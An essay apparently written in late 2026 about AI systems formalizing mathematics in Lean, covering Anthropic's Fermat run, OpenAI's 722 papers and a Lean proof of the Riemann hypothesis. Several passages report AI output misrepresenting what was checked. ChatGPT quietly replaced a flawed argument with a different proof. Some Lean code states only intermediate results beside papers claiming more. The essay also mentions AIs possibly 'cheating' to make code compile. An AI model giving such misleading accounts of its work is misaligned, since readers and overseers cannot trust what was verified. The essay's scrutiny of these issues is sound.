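Buzzard's project follows a more recent proof. Taylor planned almost the whole route, according to Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem*, the project's public repository. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard says he promised his funder that he would reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s, add the basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib, and create a document in which people can explore the modern proof. An automated count in *Verification Overview* found 1,659 proved theorems in the project and 29 with gaps.

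Anthropic's run began as a test by Tianyi Peng, a researcher there who also leads a group at Columbia University. The only Lean that people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. Anthropic reports that people's mathematical advice was limited to occasional remarks such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority".

| | Buzzard's project | Anthropic's run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | October 2024 to September 2029 | 7 to 17 August 2026 |
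| Resources | £1 million | about six billion output tokens (word fragments that the model wrote) |
| Proof | a modern one | a 1995 account of Wiles's, by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor |
| Starting point | results known by the late 1980s | Lean's three standard axioms |
| Result for others | additions to Mathlib and a document for readers | 13 million lines that Mathlib would not accept |

The agents used Mathlib throughout and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and from an earlier formalization of the theorem for regular primes. They needed the earlier formalization because, as Buzzard points out, one step of their argument covers only primes from 17 upwards. Every odd prime below 37 is regular, so that result covers the odd primes below 17.

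Anthropic hasn't published what the run cost. At an assumed price of $50 per million output tokens, six billion tokens would cost $300,000, excluding the cost of the text the agents read and the computers that ran Lean. Buzzard wondered whether Anthropic had spent more than his £1 million. Six billion tokens for 13 million lines is about 460 per line, far more than a line of Lean contains, so most of the output must have been reasoning and failed attempts.

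### How Prove2Me divides a proof

Anthropic's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The run succeeded after Peng's team switched to Prove2Me, a platform his Columbia group had built with colleagues elsewhere.

*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with having agents fill in the gaps in a shared set of Lean files. Whenever one agent changes a file, Lean has to recompile every file that depends on it, and agents working on the same file get in each other's way. Prove2Me therefore stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof. Nobody can edit a statement after it is posted, and anyone can submit a proof or a disproof.

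A proof may also use statements that nobody has proved yet. Chen and colleagues call such a proof a proof-sketch, and their example is a theorem that Hao Huang proved in 2019. By this theorem, if you choose more than half of the corners of an n-dimensional cube, some chosen corner has at least √n chosen neighbours. In a square, one of any three corners is next to the other two, and 2 is more than √2.

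Huang's proof uses a square table with one row and one column for each corner of the cube. An entry is 1 or −1 if its two corners are neighbours and 0 if they aren't. Such a table has eigenvalues, numbers that measure how strongly it stretches space in different directions. Three lemmas are enough:

- With the right choice of signs, half of the eigenvalues are √n and the other half are −√n.
- Removing rows and the matching columns lowers the eigenvalues only by a limited amount. If we keep more than half of the corners, the largest eigenvalue is still at least √n.
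- The largest eigenvalue is never more than the largest number of neighbours that any remaining corner has.

One agent can submit a short Lean proof that derives Huang's theorem from these lemmas and a small additional lemma that connects the table to the cube. Each lemma is then a separate problem, and another agent can work on it without compiling the main theorem, or break it into smaller lemmas in the same way. When every lemma has a proof, the platform marks the theorem as proved.

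In the Fermat run, dozens of agents worked on one such tree of statements. They could see which statements were still unproved and search ordinary-language descriptions of those already proved. They proved about 30,300 theorems, and the final proof uses 29,511 of them.

A false statement in the tree can waste a lot of work, so other agents usually checked each statement before work on its proof began. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reproduces some of their reasoning. About an hour and a half before the end, one agent discovered that it had approved a false lemma. It had cancelled a multiplication from both sides of an equation where that isn't allowed. Cancelling also fails on a 12-hour clock, where doubling 1 o'clock and doubling 7 o'clock both give 2 o'clock. Another lemma had passed one review because the reviewer argued, without calculating, that a case was fine.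 A second agent calculated that case and found a counterexample.

The agents also overestimated how long the work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, they planned one to three weeks for the rest of a theorem by Barry Mazur, but they finished it that evening.

### What Lean checked

Prove2Me checks each proof using only the statements of the theorems it cites, so the team did not rely on the platform's "Proved" label alone. They recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and then built them as one Lean project. They also ran automated checks that compared the theorem with a reference statement and replayed the proof through Lean's kernel and a second, independently written kernel. Both kernels accepted the proof.

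Buzzard compiled the code himself and ran the comparison tool, which found no problem. On a machine with 96 processor cores, compiling took nearly 20 times as long as Mathlib does. Even with about 500 gigabytes of memory, Lean was sluggish when he moved between files.

He writes that mathematicians learn essentially nothing about Fermat's Last Theorem from the result. He was already 99.9% sure of the proof, and most number theorists were completely sure.

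The check covers the final theorem, but the names of the intermediate results can suggest more than the code proves. In the audit that also reproduced the formal statement, Asher had one AI agent compare parts of the code with the papers they came from and a second agent challenge its report. The 1995 account defines a modular curve by its geometry, such as the existence of a certain kind of map onto it. The Lean code instead requires a modular form with matching counts, as in the example above. Mathematicians know that the two definitions are equivalent, but the audit found no formal proof of this in the code. Other results cover only Frey's curve. Asher found no mathematical error, and none of this affects the final theorem, because each step only has to be strong enough for the next. But anyone citing the code's version of Ribet's theorem would be citing a much weaker result than the one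 Ribet proved.

### Two in five statements repeated

Two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude, its AI model, what would keep the proof out of Mathlib. Claude's answer was harsher than most of the outside reviews. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement in another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. The published code has no comments because the agents' comments had mixed mathematics with bookkeeping. When Lean and Mathlib moved to newer versions, about a quarter of the proof files had to change, and 5,672 needed individual repair.

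Prove2Me's design explains much of the repetition. Agents shared the 29,511 theorems in the tree, but their proofs contain about 533,000 small lemmas that other files can't use, so an agent that needed one had to write it again. Lean developer Ullrich (2026) counted 60,475 files, compared with 8,312 in Mathlib, and attributed their small size to the platform giving each theorem its own file. This separation let the agents work in parallel but made their code harder to use afterwards.

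### A year of autoformalization

The Fermat proof came less than a year after Math Inc.'s AI formalized the prime number theorem. The work grew quickly over several projects in between.

| Date (2026) | What AI formalized | Lines | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | A topology textbook, by Josef Urban with one programming agent | 130,000 | two weeks |
| April | A 500-page combinatorics textbook, with 30,000 agents | 130,000 | one week |
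| June to July | A textbook on bandit algorithms, with six agents on Prove2Me | 151,000 | 13 days |
| August | Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 11 days |
| September to October | A theorem about the smoothness of fluid flow | 414,000 | about 48 hours |

Chen and colleagues report that formalizing the combinatorics book cost an estimated $100,000, while the book on bandit algorithms took two consumer subscriptions costing about $400. They note that the prices are not comparable and that they can't separate the effect of Prove2Me from that of better models. Many of the people behind the combinatorics project later built formal libraries that cover dozens of textbooks.

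A mathematician in Paris and colleagues formalized several theorems in two to three weeks, including the fluid theorem by Luis Caffarelli, Robert Kohn and Louis Nirenberg. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, also lists a 145-page paper of his own, which took about 36 hours and 270,000 lines to formalize. That is about 1,900 lines a page, close to the figure for Flyspeck, Hales's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. AI has made formal proofs much easier to write without making them shorter.

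The mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman has called for a Mathematics Autoformalization Project to formalize all known mathematics, which he compares to the Human Genome Project. He estimates it would take about ten billion lines of Lean. At the rate of the Fermat run, one team of agents would need about 23 years and 4.6 trillion output tokens. That would cost roughly $230 million at the price assumed above, a very large sum for mathematics but a small one for an AI company.

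### The sphere-packing team throws the code away

Some of the people who know Lean best oppose the plan. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and five other leading members of the Lean community support formalizing nearly everything but warn against doing it as quickly as possible. "A formal artifact is not worth much if nobody uses it," they write.

Their main evidence comes from sphere packing in higher dimensions. Maryna Viazovska found the densest packing in eight dimensions, and she and others then found it in 24. People were already formalizing the eight-dimensional proof when Math Inc.'s AI finished the formalization in February 2026. Avigad and colleagues accuse the company of trying to hijack the project. The original team tried to tidy up the AI's code, decided it wasn't worth the effort, and threw the code away. They are now rewriting it with a lot of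 help from AI.

The team needed definitions and lemmas that other people could understand and extend, whoever wrote them, while Math Inc.'s system had only needed to prove the theorem. Sidharth Hariharan, who spoke about the project that August, calls the team's work on the verified proof "canonisation" in *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation* (2026).

Avigad and colleagues think the Fermat code "probably has little ongoing value" for the same reason. Nobody seriously doubted either theorem, so a formal proof is useful only if people can do more with it than confirm the theorem. They also fear that a bad library would be worse than none, because once a field has a formal version of its results, researchers get little credit for writing a better one and may never get funding for a second attempt.

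One discarded proof is little evidence for a general rule, and AI systems were much weaker in February than in the autumn. But Anthropic's own account of the Fermat code describes the same faults on a much larger scale.

### What correctness is worth

Buzzard signed that essay six weeks after the Fermat announcement, which he had greeted with excitement. He had also told Anthropic that what AI formalizes is now "robust enough to be built upon". The agents did build on each other's theorems, but that doesn't make the result convenient for anyone else. Buzzard was excited about the method. If agents can formalize thousands of pages in 11 days, they can check new research as it appears, which would make refereeing far less painful. They can also go through the Langlands program, a large network of theorems and conjectures in number theory, and flag incomplete arguments. He admits he is paranoid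 about that literature, in which some papers rely on results that are only "known to the experts".

This answers the objection well, but for different theorems. A formal proof that nobody reuses adds little if everybody already believes the theorem. It is much more useful if the proof is new, or if only its authors and a referee have checked it. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, recommends formalization to mathematicians who aren't sure of their own proofs, because a failed argument will break at a particular point. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify a paper. Buzzard introduced that post by saying that he wouldn't have believed it in 2024. The resulting code doesn't need to be elegant if it is only used to check the proof.

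A second reply is that machines also need a library. In *Formalize everything, now!*, Asher (2026) gives the example of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points in the plane, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026. The new argument is short, but it relies on class field theory, a large part of number theory that Mathlib didn't contain. A formal proof that assumed two results from that theory took about 33,000 lines, while a proof without those assumptions took 1.2 million. More than 97% of the longer proof was background that the next project could have reused. Asher wants such background formalized once, in a single public library. He supports Lichtman's plan for this reason, but agrees with its critics that the Fermat code would be hard to build on.

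### What makes a library reusable

*Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right* (Alonso, 2026) summarizes the ten values for a formal library in the essay by Avigad and colleagues. The Fermat code shows why several of them matter.

- Each theorem should be as general as possible. Buzzard's project is building a general version of Wiles's main step, while the agents proved only the case they needed.
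- Each concept should have one definition, so that theorems from different projects fit together. Two libraries with different definitions of a modular curve can't use each other's results until someone proves that the definitions agree.
- The code should keep up with new versions of Lean and Mathlib. If a quarter of the files need changes after an update, somebody has to pay for those changes every time.
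- People should review additions in public, and the documentation should link them to the mathematical literature.

Review is the hardest of these to speed up. Mathlib had more than 2,600 proposed changes waiting in mid-2026 and requires contributors to understand everything an AI writes for them. A newer library, Tau Ceti, is designed to avoid this limit by having AI systems write the code and other AI systems look for flaws in it. Avigad and colleagues want to give it more resources, along with a non-profit platform whose tools mathematicians would control. They think most of mathematics could be formalized within three years.

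On 4 November the company Axiom released the largest attempt so far to formalize mathematics with AI, a version of the Stacks Project, which is an online reference work of about 7,500 pages on algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by equations. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a single library of 16 million lines, written by agents, in which a permanent label links every theorem to the original text. The agents had more to build on than they did with Fermat, because hundreds of mathematicians had spent twenty years choosing the definitions and recording which results depend on which. Axiom calls the library reusable, but that won't be clear until other people use it in their own proofs.

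The agents had to build several things that Mathlib lacked, such as modular curves and the algebra that acts on modular forms. Claude suggested a more modest use for the Fermat code, in which people could write Mathlib's versions themselves and consult the agents' files as a worked example.

Some mathematicians think writing the formal version is itself the point. Filippo Nuccio, who helps maintain Mathlib, argues in *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that people who formalize mathematics understand it better, and that the code records what they have understood. If he is right, a library written by agents loses part of its value even if it meets all ten standards.

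Dong, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *A Modern Reorganization of Mathematics*, propose instead using AI to make formal proofs easier to read. They have built a prototype for the Weil conjectures, theorems about counting the solutions of equations in finite number systems. A reader starts with the main idea and can expand each step until every detail is shown. Buzzard has promised a document of this kind for Fermat's Last Theorem. He doubts that Anthropic will write one, so he is continuing his own project.

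## OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers

About a week after Anthropic announced that its agents had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, which number theorists already believed, OpenAI began to release AI proofs of statements that nobody had proved before. The first proof solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and on 6 October 2026 the company posted 722 papers on several hundred other open questions. Checking a proof in Lean is much more useful for a new theorem than for an old one, but only to people who know exactly what Lean has checked.

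### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could determine whether a three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced on 8 September 2026 that such a fluid can.

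The prize rules list four statements, and a proof of any one of them settles the problem. In statements A and B, a fluid with no outside force on it always stays smooth. In C and D, a fluid can break down, possibly under a smooth outside force. OpenAI's system proved C and D for a fluid that starts at rest and whose energy stays finite. The theorem doesn't settle whether a fluid with no outside force can also break down.

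We can calculate the force that would produce almost any motion, but the force has to stay smooth while the speed becomes infinite. A toy equation shows why this is hard. Suppose a speed x changes at the rate x² + f, where f is the force, and we want x to become infinite at time 1.

- If x = 2/(1 − t), its rate of change is 2/(1 − t)² and x² is 4/(1 − t)². The force must be −2/(1 − t)², which also becomes infinite.
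- If x = 1/(1 − t), both terms are 1/(1 − t)², so they cancel and the force is zero.

OpenAI's solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches until it is long and thin. Its acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms all grow without limit, but they cancel to leave a smooth force.

OpenAI started work on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the Clay problems. It set groups of agents to work on all the open Clay problems, and told some groups to prove that fluids stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents over from the other problems, gave them the Euler result, and shared each group's most useful ideas with the others. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents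 started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote the Lean proof in 17 more hours.

The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens, more than 20 times as many as the Fermat run. At the price assumed for Fermat, those tokens would cost $6.5 million.

### Who deserves the credit

The rumour turned out to be about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. They had solved a version of the Euler problem with a force, building on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had begun. Scientific American reported Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related one. OpenAI denied this, saying that its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before it was public, and it recognizes their priority on the forced Euler problem.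 It says it can't rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but thinks this unlikely.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) says the dispute raises the question of whether researchers can safely use an AI company's tools on unpublished work. Lean can't help answer it, because a formal proof doesn't record where its ideas came from. Even if no data leaked, the rumour helped OpenAI by suggesting that these problems were within reach.

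Both sides used Lean to support their claims. According to The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs*, Buckmaster and Alpöge published preprints, while OpenAI described its result on a call with reporters before releasing the proof. Buckmaster held back another result because Lean had not finished checking it. In Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow observes that Lean now works as a time-stamp, letting people claim a theorem before they write an explanation others can follow.

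### How many results there were

Each of the 722 papers lists "OpenAI" as its only author. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, says that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from one prompt to one agent. This is very different from the use of 10,000 agents in September.

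Several different numbers are in circulation, mostly because they count different things.

| Number | What it counts |
| --- | --- |
| about 4,000 | problems that OpenAI gave the model |
| 372 | groups into which OpenAI sorted the results, roughly one for each problem |
| 722 | papers |
| about 45% | share of the papers that came with some Lean code, or about 325 |
| 290 | theorems with Lean code |
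| about 38 | theorems among those 290 whose code does not state the paper's main result |

The first two figures come from TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) and imply that the model made progress on about one problem in eleven. The last three come from Kevin Buzzard's post on Xena. His counts of 325 papers and 290 theorems are compatible if some papers share a formalized theorem, which is likely because there are nearly two papers for each problem. The Chinese news item *OpenAI一次性公开377项AI数学成果* (杨, 2026) gives 377 results instead of 372, perhaps because it counted separately a few that OpenAI had grouped together.

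One of the most famous results is the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns large sets of equations such as x − y = 3, where each variable has a value from 0 to k − 1 and we count in a circle, so that 0 comes after k − 1. If all the equations can hold at once, a solution is easy to find, because choosing one value determines the others. Under the conjecture, the problem becomes very hard once a few equations may fail. For a large enough k, any fast way to distinguish sets in which 99% of the equations can hold from sets in which at most 1% can would also give a fast way to solve SAT problems. It follows that for many practical problems, simple approximate methods already do as well as any fast method can, unless SAT has a fast solution.

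Another paper proves Barnette's conjecture, which is about solids, such as the cube, in which three edges meet at every corner and every face has an even number of sides. The conjecture says that on any such solid we can walk along the edges, visit each corner exactly once and return to the start. Willison (2026) quotes a comment by Jake Boggan, who had spent thousands of hours on the conjecture, on and off, over 24 years. He had enjoyed the work, and news of the proof made him "sad in a far-off way".

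### Does the code state the theorem?

Buzzard wrote his post for people who read that a proof "is checked in Lean" and want to know what to conclude. He lists questions to ask about the code, especially if an AI wrote it, starting with whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper.

In about 38 of the 290 cases, the Lean code neither proves nor states the main theorem, and often covers only intermediate results. Buzzard's example is the paper on Lech's conjecture, which dates from 1960 and concerns multiplicity, a number that measures how badly a shape behaves at a point. It is 1 where a curve is smooth and 2 where the curve simply crosses itself. The conjecture says that the multiplicity can't fall when algebraists enlarge the system of functions around the point in a certain well-behaved way. The paper claims to prove this in full, but the main theorem in the code is the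 paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls that an impressive achievement, though it isn't Lech's conjecture. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) suspects the same mismatch in the paper on the homotopy hypothesis, another well-known conjecture.

OpenAI never said that the code proved these main theorems, and Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published before some of the formalizations were complete. But a reader who sees a paper next to a folder of Lean code will easily assume that the code verifies the paper. This mistake is harder to notice than the zeros in the false version of Fermat's Last Theorem, because here the Lean theorem is true, correctly proved, and may be interesting.

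Buzzard's second question is whether the code compiles. People can check this by running it, although that may take a very large computer. Buzzard first tried the Fermat code on his own machine, in a sandbox to protect his files, but the machine ran out of memory, and he could compile the code only on a larger one that Anthropic lent him. Even when code compiles, an AI may have found a way to cheat, or Lean's kernel may have a bug, so Anthropic ran further checks on the Fermat proof.

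Buzzard complains that by mid-November nobody had systematically run such tests on OpenAI's code, though he has no reason to think it would fail them.

### Statements that nobody has read

An expert can compare a short formal statement with a paper in a few minutes, but the classification of finite simple groups is much harder to check this way. A simple group can't be broken down into smaller groups, much as a prime number can't be factored. The theorem says that every finite simple group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. The original proof spans hundreds of papers by many mathematicians, so a complete formal proof is valuable even though few people doubted the result.

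Axiom's formal statement takes a few lines, but the file that contains it builds on more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code in over 900 files. Most of that code is proofs, which don't affect what the theorem means. To confirm its meaning, a reader would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions, slightly more than the whole specification of the seL4 kernel. Most of the sporadic groups aren't in Mathlib, so an AI had to define them. The largest, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements, too many to list, so a definition has to describe the group indirectly.

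Axiom's proof is good evidence that no error in the formal statement made the theorem false, but weaker evidence that no error made it easier to prove. Suppose the definition of one sporadic group were so broad that it covered every simple group with more than a million elements. The statement would still be true but far easier to prove, and Lean would accept the proof. There is no sign that this happened, and the proof's enormous length makes it unlikely, but somebody has to read the definitions to rule it out completely.

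An open problem has no known proof to serve as evidence that its formal statement is correct. The Hodge conjecture says, roughly, that certain features of a shape defined by equations always come from smaller shapes inside it that equations also define. Its formal statement is 10,000 lines long, partly because Mathlib lacks the map from the smaller shapes to the features. If an AI refuted this statement, mathematicians would first have to find out whether the conjecture was false or one of the definitions was wrong.

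### Two different proofs of the same theorem

Even when the formal statement is right, the Lean proof may not follow the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, begin with a small example, the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof, which factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The factoring fails at x = 0, where the expression is 1 and the product is −1. ChatGPT returned a Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. Someone who saw only that the code compiled might think Lean had confirmed the original argument.

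This happens because an AI that has to produce a working Lean proof keeps revising until Lean accepts one, and nothing in that process tests whether the proof still follows the written argument. If that argument is wrong, the AI can only succeed by finding another.

They then found two such differences in the Navier–Stokes proof. One is in a lemma that takes a smooth function F, finds the function whose rate of change in a certain direction is F, and bounds that function's first m derivatives. The paper's bound uses m + 4 derivatives of F, while the Lean version needs m + 5. Both proofs split F into waves and add up their contributions. A wave of frequency k contributes about 1/k³ in the paper and about 1/k⁴ in the Lean proof, and proving the smaller contribution takes one more derivative. Both sums are finite, so both lemmas can be true, but the Lean version is weaker because its bound depends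 on more derivatives of F.

The other difference is in an estimate of the effect of pressure far from the vortex. The paper cites a published theorem to get a bound that depends on one measure of the fluid's speed. The Lean proof uses a simpler argument instead, and its bound also depends on how sharply the speed varies from place to place.

Bastounis and his colleagues accept that Lean has established the final theorem, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong, but they deny that the Lean code verifies the paper. OpenAI's repository says that it contains formalizations of "the results presented in" its papers, which is true of the main theorem but not of every lemma. The Fermat code has the same limitation, with its weaker version of Ribet's theorem, and so does Flyspeck, whose members acknowledged that they had not verified Hales's 1998 text. The difference matters to anyone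 who wants to cite a lemma from the OpenAI paper or learn its method.

The three mathematicians also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether a program stops. But people built useful provers despite Church and Turing's result, and a limit on what one method can do for every possible text implies little about a particular paper. When asked about the right passage, GPT-6 Astra pointed out each of the two Navier–Stokes differences in a little over three minutes, though checking its answers by hand took much longer.

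A tool described in *PaperFormalizer* (2026) makes part of this comparison easier. It links every assumption in a Lean theorem to the phrase in the paper that it formalizes, and marks assumptions that the paper leaves implicit, so the author can check the statement without reading the proof. In a paper on neural causal models, it led to proofs of 20 of the 29 results and refutations of two minor ones that could not be repaired. But it relies on the paper having an author who knows what its statements were supposed to mean, and OpenAI's 722 papers have no such author.

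### A wrong sign

Less than 24 hours after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. One of the three was about Weil classes, a special case of the Hodge conjecture. None of them had Lean code, and an attempt to formalize the faulty argument would have failed at the wrong sign. A dropped plus sign did similar damage in Littlewood's paper, but OpenAI's model could build two more papers on its error before any outsider had read the first.

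The Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026), in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议*, reports that OpenAI revised 14 other papers, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions. An OpenAI spokesperson described this as an iterative process and welcomed corrections. An association of mathematicians that campaigns to protect the subject from AI replied that nobody had asked for this work. It called the release a show of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Terence Tao reposted its statement.

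Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it counts only the errors found by the next day. More than half of the papers had no Lean code. For those, as for proofs written before proof assistants existed, the evidence is that competent people have read the argument and found nothing wrong.

### What readers have done with the papers

According to a post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), most or all of the papers were hard to read, even for experts. The post predicts that people will eventually understand the proofs, fix them where necessary and write enlightening versions, each of which will take time. OpenAI has admitted that the citations and explanations need to improve, and has promised to fund workshops on the major results.

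The Lean code isn't easier to follow. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compares 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects with Mathlib. A writer can shorten a proof that repeats an argument by proving the argument once as a lemma and citing it. Aryal calculated how much shorter each proof could become this way, and what share of that saving its writer had achieved. The share was 73% for Mathlib and 31% for OpenAI. OpenAI's proofs use automated tactics more often, but this explains only a small part of the gap, since the shares in proofs without them were 86% and 55%. Intermediate claims made 40% of OpenAI's proofs longer than they would have been without them, compared with 13% of Mathlib's. Mathlib is a demanding standard, since its reviewers reject clumsy code. Still, the Fermat code was also constantly repetitive, and OpenAI's projects show that the platform Anthropic's agents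 worked on can't be the whole reason for that repetition.

The Unique Games proof has had the most encouraging reception. Scott Aaronson reported on his blog in October that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. If she is right, Rav's claim that automated provers can't have new ideas is wrong, and experts can recognize such an idea even in a badly written paper. Fortnow got Claude to write a clearer version of the proof, and the post's writer wondered why OpenAI hadn't done the same.

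Rewriting a paper this way costs very little, but the new version needs checking too. Bastounis and colleagues point out that turning a Lean proof back into English raises the same problem as turning English into Lean, because someone still has to confirm that the two versions mean the same thing. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, says he believes theorems that Lean has verified but regards this as an appeal to authority. He says he doesn't know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. By that standard, hardly anyone yet knows whether most of the results in the 722 papers are true.

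## The Riemann hypothesis, proved in 17 million lines of Lean

OpenAI's 722 papers were hard to read, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came without a paper. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, with a four-page note about how he and Claude had found the argument.

### Zeros and primes

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the sum

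ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

For s = 2 the sum is about 1.645. Leonhard Euler had found that multiplying together 1/(1 − 1/pˢ) for every prime p gives the same number, so the sum contains information about all the primes. Riemann extended ζ, the zeta function, to complex numbers, which have the form a + bi, where i² = −1 and a is the real part. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It also has infinitely many other zeros, including one near ½ + 14.13i. Riemann's hypothesis is that all these other zeros have real part ½.

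The zeros determine how regularly the primes occur. A standard formula estimates about 78,628 primes below a million, and the true number is 78,498. The error in such estimates is a sum of waves, one for each zero, and the wave from a zero with real part a grows roughly like xᵃ, where x is the number we count up to. If every a is ½, the error is at most about 550 at a million and at most around 10¹⁰ at 10²⁰. A single zero with real part 0.9 could raise the error at 10²⁰ to around 10¹⁸.

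*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) points out that thousands of published results assume the hypothesis. A proof, even one that nobody can read, removes the assumption from all of them.

### What Alpöge guided and what Claude suggested

In August Anthropic reported that someone had asked Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed but improved a related result, and Alpöge was one of two Anthropic mathematicians who reviewed its work. He and Claude had worked together for months when they began the successful attempt, which lasted from 6 October to 16 November.

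The argument descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a similar problem, counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. To show that there aren't too many solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial that is zero several times over at every solution. For example, (x − 1)²(x − 2)² has degree 4 and is zero twice over at both 1 and 2. A polynomial's zeros, counted with repeats, never outnumber its degree. So if a polynomial of degree 1,100 is zero ten times over at every solution, there are at most 110 solutions.

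We can recognize a repeated zero because the polynomial's rate of change is also zero there. Whole numbers have no rate of change, so using the method on primes requires a substitute for repeated zeros. Alpöge knew a simple setting in which he could combine two ideas to get such a substitute, and he steered the work towards the matching situation for primes. This led the two of them to theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function, such as a modular form, into another with a different kind of symmetry. Each lift in a chain stands in for one repetition.

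For a sum over the powers of primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, which is a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge credits this step and many others to Claude, and says it was far ahead of him by the end.

We have only his account of who did what. Claude compiled the timeline in his note, and he warned that he had paraphrased some entries without knowing the subject well. Still, an expert clearly chose the direction. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that *Quanta Magazine* contrasted these months of repeated guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. Claude's failure in August suggests the guidance mattered, though the later attempt probably also used far more computing and perhaps a stronger model.

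A written version of the proof is more than 250,000 pages long. Alpöge found that its first theorem began with the observation that a number other than ½ is either greater or less than ½. He thought it would be wrong to publish such a document, so he released only the code. Maier reports that the mathematician Thomas Bloom was more surprised by the page count than by the claim. The code has 175,187 files and about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with almost no comments.

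### A day of checks

One day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities published *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement of "full confidence" in the proof. Volunteers had worked through the four questions Kevin Buzzard had posted on Xena the week before.

The formal statement was the easiest part, because Mathlib already had one. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, described it more than a year before the proof. An equivalent version is:

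```
def RH : Prop :=
  ∀ z : ℂ, z ≠ 1 → (∀ n : ℕ, z ≠ -2 * (n + 1)) →
    riemannZeta z = 0 → z.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number z, and z is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of z is ½. The zeta function has no value at 1, but functions in Lean need a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns a value at 1 and the statement excludes that point. The statement uses n + 1 because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, the same convention that made the short version of Fermat's Last Theorem false.

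A reader also has to trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. Experts had reviewed it, and Loeffler and Stoll had used their definitions to prove a nineteenth-century theorem of Dirichlet's about primes. A wrong definition would probably have blocked that proof. The formal statement of the Hodge conjecture has no such support.

Dozens of people then compiled the code successfully and got the same export, a file that spells out every definition and proof in Lean's underlying logic. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files in his build matched the official ones byte for byte. Otherwise, someone could have changed Mathlib's definition of the zeta function to make the theorem easy to prove.

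A symbol could have been redefined somewhere in the 17 million lines, so the proof could still have been of a different statement. Volunteers therefore wrote a separate file that contained the intended statement, used only Mathlib, and had `sorry` in place of a proof. Two independent tools compared this file with the theorem Alpöge had proved and found that the statements were identical.

Finally, several checkers went through the proof.

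| Checker | Who made it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lean's official kernel | Lean's developers | accepted all 175,187 files |
| nanoda | Chris Bailey | accepted the export in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| lean4lean | Mario Carneiro | accepted all the files, five of them only with a higher limit on steps |
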